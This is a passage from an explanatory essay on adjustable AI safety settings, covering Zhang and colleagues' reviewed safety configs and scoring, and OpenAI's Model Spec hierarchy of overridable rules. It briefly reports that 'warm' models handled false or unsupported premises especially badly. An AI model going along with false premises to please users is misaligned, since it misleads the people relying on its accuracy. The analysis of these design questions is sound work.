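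The third option is to reserve a setting for authorised people. In Zhang and colleagues' proposed system, an organisation's safety experts write a safety config that describes what the model may produce. The provider reviews the config, changes it if necessary and returns a version of the model that follows it. The organisation's other users can talk to that version but can't edit the config. One config for a game company allows slurs, graphic fights and dead bodies but not severed limbs, which a single weight on harmlessness couldn't specify.

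Zhang and colleagues trained a model on many configs, with pairs of better and worse answers under each. They report that this gave substantially better control than prompting a model with the config and a few examples, including on configs not used in training. On GPT-4o mini, adding examples to the prompt lowered the control score.

That score multiplies each answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the answer obeys the config and by −1 if it doesn't, then adds up the results. A refusal counts as zero. A model that answers nine prompts perfectly and gives a fully helpful but forbidden answer to the tenth scores 8, while one that answers seven perfectly and refuses three scores 7. The score thus lets a model make up for a violation with helpful answers elsewhere. That may be acceptable for a rule about severed limbs in a game, but a minimum level is meant to prevent it for rules that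 protect other people.

Reserving settings also favours organisations. A game company can have its configuration reviewed, but a novelist working alone may need the same violent dialogue and have nobody to vouch for them.

### What OpenAI lets users adjust

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions instead of weighting them. Since September 2025, the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline. No one can override a root rule in a conversation. The October edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) lets users and developers override defaults at the user and guideline levels. The release notes for the August 18, 2026 update mention no change to this order.

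In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted generally overrides a lower-ranked policy against abuse. Users can therefore change the model's tone, even to the point of rudeness, but extra helpfulness never justifies an exception to a root rule.

Such a rule partly covers warmth. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when someone sees the assistant as a companion. The limits are tighter for teenagers, and OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits the company to putting their safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals.

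The August 2026 update also clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which the warm models handled especially badly. If OpenAI's models follow that guidance at every warmth setting, users could choose the tone without lowering accuracy below a minimum level.
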